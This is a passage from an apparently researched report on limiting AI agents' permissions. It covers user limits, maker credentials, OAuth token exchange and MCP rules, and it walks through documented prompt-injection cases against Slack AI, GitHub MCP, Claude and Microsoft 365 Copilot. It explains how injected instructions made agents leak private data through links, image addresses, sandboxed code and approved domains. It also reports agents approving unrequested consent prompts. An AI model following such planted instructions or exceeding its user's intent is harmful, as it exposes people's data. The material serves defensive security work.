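The simplest form of the user limit gives the agent the permissions of whoever spoke last, and it exposes the salaries. If Priya asks why the project is over budget, the agent may quote what Omar and Lena's colleagues earn. Priya could have pasted the same figures into the channel herself, but she would have known what she was posting. Tom's permissions suit the channel even less, because they let the agent show server logs to Priya and Lena but stop it from using a budget that all three may read.

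Only the permissions that all readers share prevent both leaks. If r₁ to rₙ are the people who can read the channel, the agent may draw on

readable(a) = C(a) ∩ P(r₁) ∩ … ∩ P(rₙ)

This rule intersects the permissions of the people who will see the agent's output, whereas the author limit intersects those of the people who wrote its input. The set of permissions they share shrinks as more people join the channel. If a contractor who may read only the handbook joins, the agent can no longer discuss the budget there. The contractor may also be able to scroll back to the agent's earlier answers.

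Limiting the agent to the permissions that all its readers share is too strict for actions that change something. If Priya is allowed to approve invoices and asks the agent to approve one, it shouldn't refuse because Lena isn't allowed to, since Lena would only read the confirmation. A sensible design would use the readers' shared permissions to limit what the agent reveals, and the permissions of the person asking to limit what it changes. South reports that there is no standard method for finding the shared permissions, and that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

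An administrator could avoid the calculation by giving the agent its own account with access to the handbook and the budget. The agent could then do the same work in this channel without borrowing anyone's credentials. But somebody would have to remember to remove its access to the budget when the contractor joined.

### Agents that run as the person who built them

An agent without its own account has to use someone else's. In Copilot Studio, this is often the account of the employee who built the agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker. If a maker connects a tool with their own credentials, everyone who uses the agent works through the maker's account. Microsoft warns that users might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker has permission for. Microsoft allows both makers' and users' credentials by default, and TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions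 Expand the Blast Radius* reports that a tool's connection uses the maker's unless somebody changes it.

If m is the maker, such an agent has the permissions P(m) ∩ C(a), whoever prompts it. The maker's account has become a service account, but the company chose its permissions for the maker's job, not the agent's. If the maker is an administrator, an injection in a colleague's session can reach whatever the administrator has connected, which according to TechNadu may include mail, files and source code. The logs are also misleading, because according to a Microsoft training page, an agent with event triggers performs all its actions "as you" (the maker), even when other people use it.

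Microsoft recommends using the maker's credentials only for low-risk purposes, such as a weather forecast, or where everyone implicitly has access to the service. But according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, a trigger that starts an agent when something happens can use only the maker's credentials. D365Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* contradicts this, reproducing a notice that Microsoft would let triggers run on users' credentials from June 2025.

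According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, the setting that blocks makers' credentials was due for general release on August 25, 2026, and would be off by default. Once an administrator switches it on, it applies immediately to every existing agent in that part of the company, and the scheduled ones fail. Microsoft is also developing a way to prevent makers from sharing agents that depend on their credentials (*Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing*, 2026). Neither control gives a scheduled agent another account to use, but an agent identity could provide one with only the permissions the agent's job requires.

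### Checking the caller as well as the agent

The main objection to separate identities is that they can bring back the confused deputy problem. If the ticket agent gets its own account and the ticket system checks only that account's permissions, Sam can read strangers' tickets through it, just as with a service account. Logging the agent's identity helps trace the leak afterwards but doesn't prevent it. South expects most companies to start with an "enhanced service account", which adds details such as the agent's model and version to an ordinary program's identity, but no information about the user, such as Sam, who prompts it.

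The same problem can arise in tools. MITRE advises (AML.M0028) that a tool shared by several agents should take on the identity, permissions and restrictions of the agent that calls it. This stops an agent with few permissions from using a tool's broader ones. But if the agent is privileged, the tool acts with those privileges for anyone who can prompt the agent.

Some designs check both the user's permissions and the agent's. In Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, the agent identity needs its own delegated permissions, and the user has to consent to its access, according to *Agent OAuth flows*. The agent can then use only those of the user's permissions that the company and the user have delegated to it. This is P(u) ∩ C(a) again, so the two views agree whenever an agent is working for one logged-in user. The separate identity also lets the service recognise which agent is calling.

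South describes how such a check could sit in a gateway. The gateway intercepts each request, reads the identities of the user and the agent, and asks a separate policy service whether to allow the request. It also records both identities. If an older service doesn't support agent identities, the gateway can exchange the agent's token for the simple key that the service expects. That key doesn't identify who is behind the request, so the older service depends entirely on the gateway's check.

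A check on the caller is possible for the help desk agent too, but it can't be a check on what the caller may do directly. It has to cover what the caller may request. Let Q(u) be the set of actions that user u may ask the agent to carry out. The rule becomes

allowed(u, a) = Q(u) ∩ C(a)

Lee may request a reset link for Lee's own account, and the agent may send it. The agent may also send a reset link for Dana's account, but Lee may not request one. Similarly, a shop could let Sam request a refund for Sam's own order without letting Sam issue refunds. Companies have records of what each user may do directly, but somebody has to write the rules for what each user may ask the agent to do. The list of rules should be short for an agent that offers a few fixed services.

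An agent that sometimes acts for a user and sometimes for itself has two sources of authority, like Tymshare's compiler, and something has to determine which one applies to each request. If the model could choose, an injected instruction might make it repeat a refused request under the agent's own account. The harness can choose instead, based on how the run began. A request from Sam's login session would always use Sam's permissions, and a nightly job would use the agent's. Microsoft offers separate access policy templates for these two kinds of work.

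Even the right identity only shows a service who is making a request. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Instructions in a stranger's ticket can still get Dana's agent to email out a customer list if Dana and the agent are both allowed to send it.

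## What can go wrong within the user's own permissions

The user of a personal assistant owns the mailbox, files and accounts it works with. The user's permissions, P(u), therefore cover everything the agent can reach, and limiting the agent to them removes almost nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent, Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, looks through old ones for context and sends replies. A spammer's email could make it forward private messages or send phishing emails to the user's friends, and the user's permissions allow both.

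### What an assistant stores about its owner

An assistant can leak private information without access to a mailbox. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, keeps a summary of each user's recent conversations and can search older ones. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that a hostile website could extract some of this information while Claude was browsing. When Paul ran the attack on Paul's own account, the website's server recorded a full name, an employer and a home town, while the conversation on the screen looked normal.

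Anthropic had tried to prevent this. Claude's browsing tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't simply have Claude write private data into a new address and visit it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Paul's attack used that exception. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has since removed the exception and said it had already found the flaw itself.

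No permission check on the user would have helped, because everything that leaked was the user's own information.

### A post in Slack and an issue on GitHub

The user limit restricts more in a workplace, because colleagues have different access rights. Slack AI, an add-on to the chat service Slack, answers questions using a company's messages and documents. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) explains that in August 2024 Slack AI searched only data the person asking could access, so the user limit was in force.

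PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could obtain data from private channels they didn't belong to by posting in a public one. In the example, the victim could see an API key, a credential for a program, in a private channel. When the victim asked about the key, Slack AI could produce a link with the key in its address. If the victim clicked the link, the key would be sent to the attacker's server.

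The victim might never have seen the attacker's post, because Slack AI also searched public channels they hadn't joined. Slack considered this intended behaviour, according to Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection*. The attacker still needed an account in the same workspace. PromptArmor demonstrated the leak but had not found a case of actual theft. SC Magazine's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published.

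On GitHub, where developers store and share software, the attacker could be a stranger. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) examined GitHub's official connector, which lets an agent work in a user's repositories, the folders that hold project code. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. In the demonstration, a developer used Claude Desktop to work on one public and one private repository. An instruction in a stranger's issue led the agent to put private information into a proposed change to the public repository, where the stranger could read it.

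The user limit applied here too. The connector used the developer's own account, according to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, and the demonstration didn't exploit any bug in its code. Invariant's researchers told DevClass (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*) that the problem was architectural. Developers could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected many would choose "always allow".

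In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the connector's tool calls in public repositories for passwords and other credentials, partly to counter injections (GitHub, 2025). This stops the most dangerous data from leaking by this route, but the scanner presumably still lets through a private design document or a customer list.

### How two permitted calls make a leak

Suppose an agent reads a private file f and then emails its contents to an outsider, r, from the user's mailbox, m. The user limit tests the two calls separately:

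(read, f) ∈ P(u)  and  (send, m) ∈ P(u)

Both statements are true, so both calls go ahead. The harm is in the connection between them, because the contents of f have reached someone for whom

(read, f) ∉ P(r)

Neither check of the user's permissions covers what r may read. In the ServiceNow test, too, the administrator had permission to read one ticket and write in another.

A system can check whether the recipient is allowed to read the data, as FIDES does with its lists of permitted readers. But if it always required the recipient to have access already, nobody could email a contract to a new client, who normally has no right to read it until someone sends it. Companies let staff share files because they trust staff to decide what to send and to whom. An agent with the user's token has the same permission to share, but after an injection the attacker makes that decision.

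Removing the permission to send email doesn't necessarily prevent the leak, because a tool that only reads the web can also send information out. When it requests a web page or an image, the address it requests can contain data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the ways to do this as "almost limitless" and includes among them a link that the user clicks, as in the Slack case.

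### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about an attack they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee one email and obtain private data from the text Copilot had retrieved to answer the employee's questions, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft finished the patch in May and the researchers published their findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

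*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's existing defences against such attacks in turn, including a classifier trained to recognise injections and a filter that removed links. Microsoft said that no attacker had used the flaw to reach customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more attacks on the same product, found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak and now works for the security company Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each attack began with an outsider's unread email in the user's inbox. When the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed its hidden instructions.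 The attacks differed in how the data got out.

| How data could leave Copilot | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|
| In the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched | November 15 |
| In a link inside a document that Copilot saved, which Microsoft's background software later processed | November 11 |
| Through code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no network access | September 17 |

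The user limit apparently applied in both years. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) notes that what Copilot can read depends on permissions. The attacks didn't require it to read anything its user couldn't. Checking each tool call might not have helped much either, because in two of the three ReLeak attacks, Copilot only showed an image or saved a document, and other Microsoft software made the request that sent the data out.

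Cato knows of no real attacks that used these flaws, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). In Faisal's report, Cato's researchers complain that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, but other researchers also found leaks in Copilot during 2026. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported one that required a single click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another, which the security company Varonis had found.

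Vendors usually respond by blocking the route the data took, which leaves the model as easy to deceive as before. Limiting an agent to approved destinations can also fail to stop leaks. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could by default contact only certain internet domains. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that an attacker could have it upload the user's files to Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list and where the attacker also had an account. The DelegateGuard paper had proved that rules on destinations can't prevent a leak if an outsider can read one of the permitted destinations, as the attacker could here.

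### How often the attacks succeed now

All of these attacks were demonstrations, most of them by companies that sell security. Some recent tests suggest that such attacks are now much harder to carry out.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes how Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an AI personal assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but Fiu never leaked the secrets. Fiu ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had trained to resist injections, and its written safety rules were only a few lines long.

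The experiment was easier for the agent than ordinary use in some respects. Fiu had instructions not to answer emails, although it was able to, so attackers first had to make it reply. It also received so many attacks that it noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. At first it read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately. After the experiment, Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection, but he expects weaker models to do worse.

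Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents. None of the 720 attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

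The 720 failed attempts can't rule out a small risk. If the true success rate were 0.4%, all 720 would still fail about one time in 18, even if the attempts were independent, which attempts in the same 72 scenarios are not. An attacker who can send thousands of emails might accept a 0.4% success rate. Attackers are also taking more interest. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The ReLeak researchers reported their successful attacks in July and August 2026, about when Anthropic's test took place.

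### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, and its ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Whoever controls the untrusted content can then try to steal the data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

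Willison thinks communication is usually the easiest thing to restrict, because an assistant is of little use without private data, and one that reads email can hardly avoid text by strangers. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts communication by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says that injections can still enter through a web page or an uploaded file and make an answer less accurate. It doesn't intend the mode for everyone, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at elevated risk, who may find it worth losing some features. Willison thinks the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

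The trifecta covers theft but not other kinds of damage. Suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and can delete its user's files, but can't contact anyone outside. It lacks the trifecta's third element, so an attacker can't use it to steal the files, but a planted instruction can still make it delete them. OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as also aiming to stop data from leaving.

### Meta's Rule of Two

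In October 2025 Meta adapted the idea to cover more than theft. Its Agents Rule of Two says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can "change state or communicate externally".

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta says this requirement should hold until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

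Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to Email-Bot. The bot could read only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could work without sensitive data, such as in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send an email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. For a coding agent that can alter a company's working systems, Meta proposes filtering all the agent's inputs by author. This resembles the author limit, but it keeps strangers' text out instead of reducing the agent's permissions.

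The two rules give different answers about destructive acts.

| What the agent can do | Possible harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read strangers' emails and private files, and write to outsiders | Leak | Present | Requires supervision |
| Read strangers' emails and delete private files, but contact nobody outside | Lost files | Absent | Requires supervision |
| Read suppliers' invoices and pay them from the company's account, with no private data to leak | Payment to a fraudster | Absent | Requires supervision |
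| Read strangers' comments and edit a public web page, with no access to private data | Vandalised page | Absent | Depends on what counts as sensitive |

Meta's rule covers destructive acts only if "sensitive systems" means anything the owner would mind having changed, whether or not it is secret. Otherwise, the public page in the last row might reasonably count as not sensitive, and the agent would have only two of Meta's properties. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram as labelling any two together "Safe", but the owner would still object to the vandalism. Meta's own example of an agent without sensitive access works in a test environment, where damage wouldn't matter.

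A similar problem arises when an agent changes its properties partway through a session, which Meta allows. An agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. This prevents a leak, but the text from the web is still in the agent's context. If the agent can alter records in those systems, an instruction in that text can still make it delete them. To follow the rule, the agent must lose the ability to change anything as well as the ability to communicate when it switches.

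For payments, the rule relies heavily on human approval. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks its user to confirm every booking and deposit, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm without thinking. Meta also doesn't claim that the rule protects against an agent's own mistakes. The rule lets a coding agent that reads only trusted text work unsupervised, even though the agent could delete a database through a simple error. Meta calls the rule "a supplement — and not a substitute" for principles such as least privilege.

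### One person's files or everyone's

Supporters of the user limit can accept all this and reply that the limit still caps the loss at what one person can access.

Suppose a company stores 2 million files and gives its agent a service account that can read them all. A clerk is allowed to read 200 of the files, and an executive 50,000. An attacker's email tricks the agent into sending out every file it can read.

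| Whose agent the attacker deceives | Files lost without the user limit | Files lost with the user limit | Share of all files lost with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | 2,000,000 | 200 | 0.01% |
| The executive's | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 2.5% |

The user limit reduces the loss by a factor of 10,000 if attackers deceive the clerk's agent, but only by a factor of 40 if they deceive the executive's. Attackers can choose whom to write to. If they care only about the number of files, one success against the executive is worth as much to them as 250 against clerks.

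The company could give the executive's agent a model that better resists prompt injection. If attacks on it then succeeded only a hundredth as often as attacks on the clerk's agent, the average attempt would still yield two and a half times as many files, because the executive's agent can read 50,000 files and the clerk's can read 200. To make the clerk's agent the better target, the company would have to make the executive's agent more than 250 times as hard to deceive, or reduce what it can read.

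An attacker can also send the same email to everyone. If it deceives the agents of users u₁ to uₖ, the cap becomes the union of their permissions:

P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ)

Together, 99 such clerks and one executive can read at most 69,800 files, about 3.5% of the total, and fewer if their access overlaps. Even an attack that deceives all 100 agents would therefore expose far less than one successful attack on an agent with the unrestricted service account.

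The number of files is only a rough guide to the damage. The Slack demonstration exposed a single API key, but such a key can give access to another system with millions of records. If the agent can make payments, the most an attacker can take is whatever the user is allowed to spend, and one transfer made with an executive's permissions could cost more than the loss of every file a clerk can read.

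The operator can limit the damage further by giving the agent fewer permissions than its user has. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials that work only on test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little from them. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recommends sandboxes, which restrict the files and programs a compromised agent can reach. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, but according to its documentation this is "not a perfect security boundary".

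Limiting an agent to its user's permissions helps the owner of a personal assistant least. A leak of the clerk's 200 files exposes a ten-thousandth of what the company stores, but a personal assistant that leaks everything it can read may expose years of its owner's private correspondence without exceeding that one person's permissions.

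## Carrying the user's identity to every tool call

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions can keep a leak to one clerk's 200 files only if the system that stores the files can identify the user behind each request. An agent's request usually passes through several programs before it reaches the data, and any of them can replace the user's identity with its own.

### Where Sam's identity disappears

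Sam, the customer who is allowed to read only one of the company's 10,000 tickets, logs in to the support site, which starts a session tied to Sam's account. Sam then asks the agent whether an engineer has replied. The model produces a call to the ticket search function, and the harness sends it to a tool server, the program that runs the function. The tool server queries the database that holds the tickets. After the login, the request passes between components three times.

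| Handover | Credential in a common arrangement | Credential that keeps Sam's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Support site to agent | Sam's session | Sam's session |
| Agent to tool server | One key for all users | A token that names Sam |
| Tool server to database | A service account that can read 10,000 tickets | A new token that names Sam |

In the common arrangement, the agent does not pass on Sam's identity when it calls a tool. The tool server and the database receive only a search phrase and a credential that is the same for every user, so neither can apply the company's record of what Sam may read, even if that record is correct.

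Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, a blog post from a company that sells access control, suggests one reason an agent may not pass the user's identity to its tools. Agents often run in short-lived containers that keep nothing about the user between calls, so passing along trustworthy user details takes extra engineering, which many prototypes skip. The omission is easy to miss because a prototype with a single test user behaves the same whether or not it passes on that user's identity.

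Older systems can make the last replacement unavoidable. If a database has one account for the whole application, it can't distinguish Sam from Dana, whatever the tool server sends. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) discuss such systems in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. They acknowledge that agents may need secondary credentials for these systems, and suggest that an agent exchange its own credential for one the older system accepts. They call permanent API keys an "antipattern", because such keys convey no identity and are hard to replace.

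The tool server can still limit Sam's access to a database that has a single account, as long as it receives Sam's identity. The tool server adds a condition to every query so that the database returns only tickets Sam may read. This protection depends on the tool server's code, and one function that omits the condition exposes all 10,000 tickets. OWASP's advice to let the downstream system decide avoids this weakness, but only where that system can recognise individual users.

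### A user number that the model fills in

The tool server needs to know who the user is. The harness should take that identity from the login session and attach it to the call after the model has produced it. If a developer instead adds a user number to the function's parameters, the model fills it in from the conversation, which is how Quarkslab's medical assistant returned another patient's history.

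The same mistake is less obvious when a server has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions of its own, so the server issues a handle for the cart, and the agent returns the handle as an ordinary value in the next call. An attacker who obtains or guesses Dana's handle could submit it from a different account and see or change Dana's cart. MCP's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle with a user ID taken from the verified token, and refusing the handle if anyone else presents it.

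Credentials should also stay out of the conversation. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, write that the model must have no access to them, because an injection could make the model disclose or use them. An IETF working group has since based a document on their draft.

Messages between agents need the same caution. If a support agent tells a finance agent that Dana has approved a refund, an attacker could have caused that message, so the finance agent needs a credential that the support agent's model can't generate.

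### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth supplies such a credential, an access token, through an authorization server that handles logins and consent. But a token made for the agent may not suit the ticket database, which may belong to a different system and need narrower permissions.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. Suppose Dana asks the ticket agent at 10:00 to summarise ticket 412. The exchange has four steps:

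1. The harness sends the authorization server Dana's token, in a field called *subject_token*, to identify the person it is working for.
2. It adds the agent's own token, in a field called *actor_token*, and asks for permission to read tickets in the ticket database.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can include a *may_act* field that names the agent allowed to do so.
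4. The authorization server issues a new token for the ticket database, which the agent presents with its request.

The new token can represent either delegation or impersonation.

| Field in the new token | Meaning | Delegation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | Whose rights the token carries | Dana | Dana |
| act | Who is using those rights | Ticket agent | Absent |
| aud | Which service should accept it | Ticket database | Ticket database |
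| scope | Which operations it permits | Read tickets | Read tickets |
| exp | When it expires | 10:05 | 10:05 |

With impersonation, the database can't detect that an agent is involved. Impersonation is the only possible result if the harness leaves out the agent's own token. It isn't necessarily reckless, since the token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, and the database can apply the user limit because the token identifies the rights as Dana's.

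With delegation, the database can also apply the agent's ceiling:

allowed = scope(token) ∩ P(sub) ∩ C(act)

The database has to check the user's own permissions as well as the token's scopes, because scopes only describe kinds of operation. Sam's and Dana's tokens might both have the scope for reading tickets, so the database has to look up which tickets the person named in the token may read. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake.

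Token exchange is easiest within a single company. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a harder case, in which Alice has an agent book a business trip. The request starts in her employer's systems, passes to a booking company and ends at one of that company's internal tools. A different authorization server may issue the token at each stage, and the existing standards don't specify a consistent way to name the agent in all the token types involved.

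Many services work around this by inferring the agent from the application's registration number, which fails if one registered application runs several agents. McGuinness proposes that every token keep Alice as the subject and name whoever is currently acting for her. McGuinness deliberately leaves each organisation to decide whether that agent may act for Alice. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, for agents acting on behalf of users, would have named the specific agent when asking for the user's consent, but it has expired.

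### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP matters here because many agents use it to reach their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. In MCP's terms, the tool server is an MCP server and the agent's software is a client.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server from forwarding the token it received, although that would be the easiest way to carry Dana's identity along. The server must accept only tokens issued specifically for it. If it needs data from another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

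Suppose Dana connects the agent to a ticket server and to a weather server run by a stranger. If both accepted the same token, the stranger could use the token the agent sends with a weather request to read Dana's tickets. A token that names its intended service won't work elsewhere, as long as the other services check the name. Forwarding tokens also makes logs less reliable, because a request can appear to come from a different program than the one that sent it.

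Under this rule, the tool server must find another way to identify Dana to the database. In the blog post *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (2025), a developer complained that the June 2025 version banned forwarding but gave no standard way to log in to the systems behind a server. According to the post, even official implementations couldn't follow the recommended practice.

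Under the July 2026 version, the server may act as an OAuth client of the other service, so it could ask Dana for a second consent or use token exchange. But the ban on forwarding doesn't itself require the second token to represent Dana. A server could reject every wrongly addressed token, never forward a token, and still query the database through a service account that can read all 10,000 tickets.

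The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so not every MCP server has to check tokens. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the agent's software should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings it was started with. This suits a single user's laptop, but if a company later puts the same program behind a shared agent, everyone who uses the agent uses the credentials in those settings.

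In practice, servers often fall short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Some of those without authentication may provide only public information. But all 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one flaw in how they authenticated users.

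MCP also has rules against a confused deputy attack that doesn't involve a model at all. Some MCP servers connect many client programs to an outside service, such as a file store, but are registered there under one fixed ID. The attack works as follows:

1. Dana connects to the file store through the MCP server and consents. The file store leaves a cookie in Dana's browser to record this consent for the server's ID.
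2. An attacker registers a new client program with the MCP server and sends Dana a link that starts a connection for it.
3. Dana clicks. The file store recognises the server's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the file store as Dana.

The server is the deputy here because it lets a stranger's program use the consent Dana gave for a different program. MCP requires such a server to get Dana's consent for each client before contacting the outside service. The server's consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show where the tokens will go.

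A consent page protects Dana only if Dana, not the agent, answers it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) found that browser agents may approve access requests that their task never mentioned.

### Scopes that grow and tokens that outlast a right

The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft on AI agents, explains that OAuth mostly assumes a user is present to approve a fixed set of scopes at the start. But an agent may need another permission halfway through a job, possibly while its user is asleep.

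When an MCP server refuses a call for lack of permission, it should list the scopes that the call needs. The client should then request these together with all the scopes it had requested before:

new scopes = earlier scopes ∪ scopes needed now

This keeps the agent from losing a permission that another operation still needs. But the set of scopes never shrinks unless something else reduces it, so scopes can accumulate from one task to the next, as "always allow" approvals do.

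The starting set can also be too large. Under the Model Context Protocol, if a server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The reasoning is that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter, so the user and the authorization server should decide. Servers are supposed to publish only a minimal list, but if one lists every scope it offers, Dana's consent screen includes permissions for reading, deleting and administration, and Dana has to work out which of them a summary requires.

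A token can also remain valid after the user's permissions change. Suppose the company removes Dana's access to tickets at 10:10, while the agent has a token that is valid until 11:00. If the ticket database looks up Dana's permissions for every request, the agent loses access immediately. If the database relies on the token instead, the agent can read tickets for another 50 minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder described this danger of relying on remembered results of permission checks.

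Token exchange can lengthen the delay. As Jones and colleagues explain, an exchange is a single event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. Cancelling Dana's original token won't necessarily cancel the one the agent obtained with it. In the standard's example of impersonation, the new token expires about 50 minutes after the token it replaced.

Short token lifetimes reduce the problem, and MCP recommends them to limit the damage from leaked tokens. A five-minute token limits the delay to five minutes, but only if the authorization server checks Dana's current rights each time it issues another. Long jobs, however, need access for longer. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July 2026 version of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent with a refresh token could keep working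 for days after Dana last logged in, so a lookup at the database is safer where the database supports it.

### Frameworks that check the tool but not the values

Even if Dana's identity reaches the tool server intact, some code still has to check each call against a set of permissions before the call runs. Developers might expect their agent framework to do this.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used packages. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are general frameworks for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized.

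LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model names, usually checks that the values have the right format, and runs it. This check can reject a malformed account number but not an attacker's, which has the same format as a legitimate one. LlamaIndex works much the same way, and developers can add approval steps or their own checks in both. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the key the agent uses, but within those restrictions it forwards the amount and customer the model chooses. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's remote server may have further checks.

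Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the gap with a simulated shop. A fixed tool call, standing in for the output of a deceived model, changed the account that receives the shop's income to an attacker's. LangChain ran it. The same call failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check each call in five stages:

1. It refuses any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list.
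2. It compares restricted values, such as an account number, with the values the operator has approved.
3. For payments and refunds, it requires an amount between zero and the operator's maximum.
4. For actions that would do harm if repeated, it requires a key that identifies the operation, so that a second attempt is recognisable.
5. It refuses everything that hasn't passed all the earlier stages, including any call that causes an error in the check itself.

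The check does not use a model, and its policy must come from a source that no model can influence. Otherwise, an injection could change the list of approved accounts and make the check useless.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which included account names with invisible characters and amounts that weren't ordinary numbers. In a second test, another model, GLM-5.2, made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. Of these, 29 were unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, nine were malformed, and two were legitimate. In a third test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

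These tests are small. The 48 attempts had already exposed a fault in an earlier version, which Mellafe Zuvic then repaired. That version refused amounts above the maximum but let through the value "not a number", because checking whether it is greater than the maximum returns false. The final score of zero comes partly from fixing the program until it passed, and the program could still have faults that the 48 attempts don't cover. The ten legitimate calls are even weaker evidence, because a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten would still allow all ten about 35% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that the results apply only to these attacks and leaves longer tests by outsiders for later.

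The audit doesn't depend on these numbers, because anyone can read the code and see that the check is missing. How much the gap matters depends on how often models produce unauthorized calls. In a related test by Mellafe Zuvic, the injections presented the forbidden action as a step the user's task required. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for high-volume work, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models.

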